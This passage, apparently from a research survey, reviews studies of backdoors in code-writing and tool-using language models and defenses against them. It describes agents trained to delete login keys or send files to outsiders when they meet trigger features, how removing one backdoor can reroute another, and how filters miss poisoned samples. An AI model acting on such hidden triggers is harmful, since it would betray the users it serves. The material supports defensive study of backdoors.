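Huang and colleagues tested a defense on tool-using agents built on Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. The tasks came from daily life, office work and banking. None involved programming, but the malicious actions included deleting a directory of login keys and sending a file to an outsider. The triggers were features of the situation, such as the user's location, network address or language. Once installed, the backdoors worked on nearly 100% of inputs with the trigger and almost never without it.

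The defender in these experiments has the model's weights but knows nothing about the backdoor. The defender first trains a second backdoor with a known trigger into the model, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. The defender hopes that removing the known backdoor also removes the unknown one.

The first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors in 115 experiments. The paper gives the other outcomes as 19 rerouted, 10 partly preserved and 15 fully preserved. These are probably percentages rather than counts, because they add up to 44, which is the percentage left after the erased backdoors.

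In rerouting, the original trigger still works but causes the second backdoor's action. For example, a request in French that used to make the agent delete a directory might now make it send a file to someone else. An evaluator who measured only the original action would report that the ASR had fallen to zero. Classifiers have a simpler version of this problem because they have few other labels to switch to. For an agent, the evaluator has to check which actions each trigger causes after the defense, including actions that weren't part of the original attack.

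The second step was more successful. In 35 of 40 runs, the original backdoor's ASR fell below 5%. This is a good result for a defender with so little information, but 5 of the 40 original backdoors still worked at least 5% of the time. The outcome also depended on how the defender trained the model to behave:

| Training in the second step | Original ASR below 5% |
|---|---|
| Complete the user's task and ignore the trigger | 21 of 22 runs |
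| Mention the trigger, refuse the malicious action and continue | 14 of 18 runs |

Backdoors were harder to remove when a model had several. When the researchers installed two to four together, the first step erased only 36% of them. If the defender knew one of the triggers and removed that backdoor directly, 52 of the 60 measurements of the other backdoors also fell below 5%.

The backdoors may have been easier to change because the researchers trained the agents to announce a trigger with a fixed phrase, such as "Language trigger detected!", before acting on it. This let them measure recognition of the trigger separately from the malicious action, but a real attacker would have no reason to include an announcement. All triggers of the same type also shared a phrase. When the known and unknown triggers were of the same type, the original backdoor never survived the first step intact. The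 shared phrase is a likely reason, so a backdoor without an announcement might behave differently.

Huang and colleagues made the separate measurement on three models. After the second kind of training in the table, all three still recognized the defender's trigger every time, although they no longer carried out its action. One repaired model's internal activity also contained traces of the original trigger. A low ASR therefore doesn't show that a model has forgotten the trigger, so a defender should repeat the test after any further training.

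The confusion between triggers suggests another check for models of any size, which is to measure the false-trigger rate on odd but harmless inputs, such as comments or dead code that the attacker never used. A backdoored model may respond to unusual inputs in general, not only to the exact trigger in its training data. Evaluators usually measure the false-trigger rate on ordinary inputs, which would not reveal this.

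### What may carry over

Results are most likely to carry over for filters that check only the training data. KillBadCode doesn't use the model being trained, so it finds the same poisoned samples whether the dataset is used to train CodeT5 or a much larger model. The spectral method also finds the same samples if the defender takes the representations from a fixed separate model such as CodeBERT.

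Even then, a large model may need more or fewer of the remaining samples than a small one to learn the backdoor. An assistant's training set also mixes many programming languages with documentation, conversations and other text, so a token that looks out of place in a collection of short Python functions might be common there.

Failures can carry over too, although some become outdated as models improve. Yan and colleagues tested language models on 150 insecure programs that GPT-4 had rewritten to avoid detection by GPT-4 itself. When asked about the specific flaw, GPT-4 recognized it in 23% of the programs, GPT-5 mini in 98% and GPT-5.4 in all of them. A researcher who had tested only GPT-4 might have concluded that language models can't detect such code. The test doesn't measure how often the models raise false alarms, because every program was insecure and a model that always answered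 "yes" would have scored 100%.

### What small models can and cannot establish

The best argument for studying small models is that researchers can repeat and control the experiments. Le and colleagues, for example, ran 252 experiments with the spectral method and could change the trigger while keeping the data and model the same. Nobody outside the companies that build commercial assistants can run such controlled experiments on those assistants. Even TrojAI's first round on large language models had only 12 test models.

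Results on small models can also disprove general claims. If a developer claims that a filter finds poisoned samples with any trigger, KillBadCode's failure on renamed variables is a counterexample, regardless of the size of the model trained afterwards. BAIT's results on 7-billion-parameter models likewise disprove the claim that a scanner for ordinary text will work on any language model.

The opposing argument is that a success doesn't generalize in the same way. A defense that protects CodeT5 has protected one model with a short input, a fixed target and a single round of fine-tuning. Applying the result to an assistant requires assuming that none of these conditions mattered. The experiments with CodeGen, ONION and *Sleeper Agents* give reasons to doubt that assumption for model size, input length and later training. A failure on a small model doesn't prove that the defense would fail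 on a large one either, since defenses that use a language model as a judge improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5 mini.

Both arguments are sound because they concern different claims. Small models are suitable for ruling out defenses, finding out why they fail and choosing which ones are worth a more expensive test on a large assistant, but they can't replace that test. The studied models that write code or use tools are much closer to assistants in their tasks than in their size.

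| Study | Models used to test defenses | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubel and colleagues | 350 million parameters | Python completion | Fine-pruning worked; static analysis did not |
| Yan and colleagues | 111 with about 7 billion, 6 with 14 to 34 billion | Python completion | CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models of about 7 billion |
| Yang, Hu and colleagues | About 7 billion | Verilog generation | SCD reduced the average ASR to about 2% |
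| Huang and colleagues | About 8 billion | Tool use outside programming | The original ASR fell below 5% in 35 of 40 runs |

Many developers now use coding assistants that combine a large model, a long context, several training stages and programming tools. None of the four studies tests that combination. The study of agents comes closest to an assistant's behavior, but its agents wrote no code.
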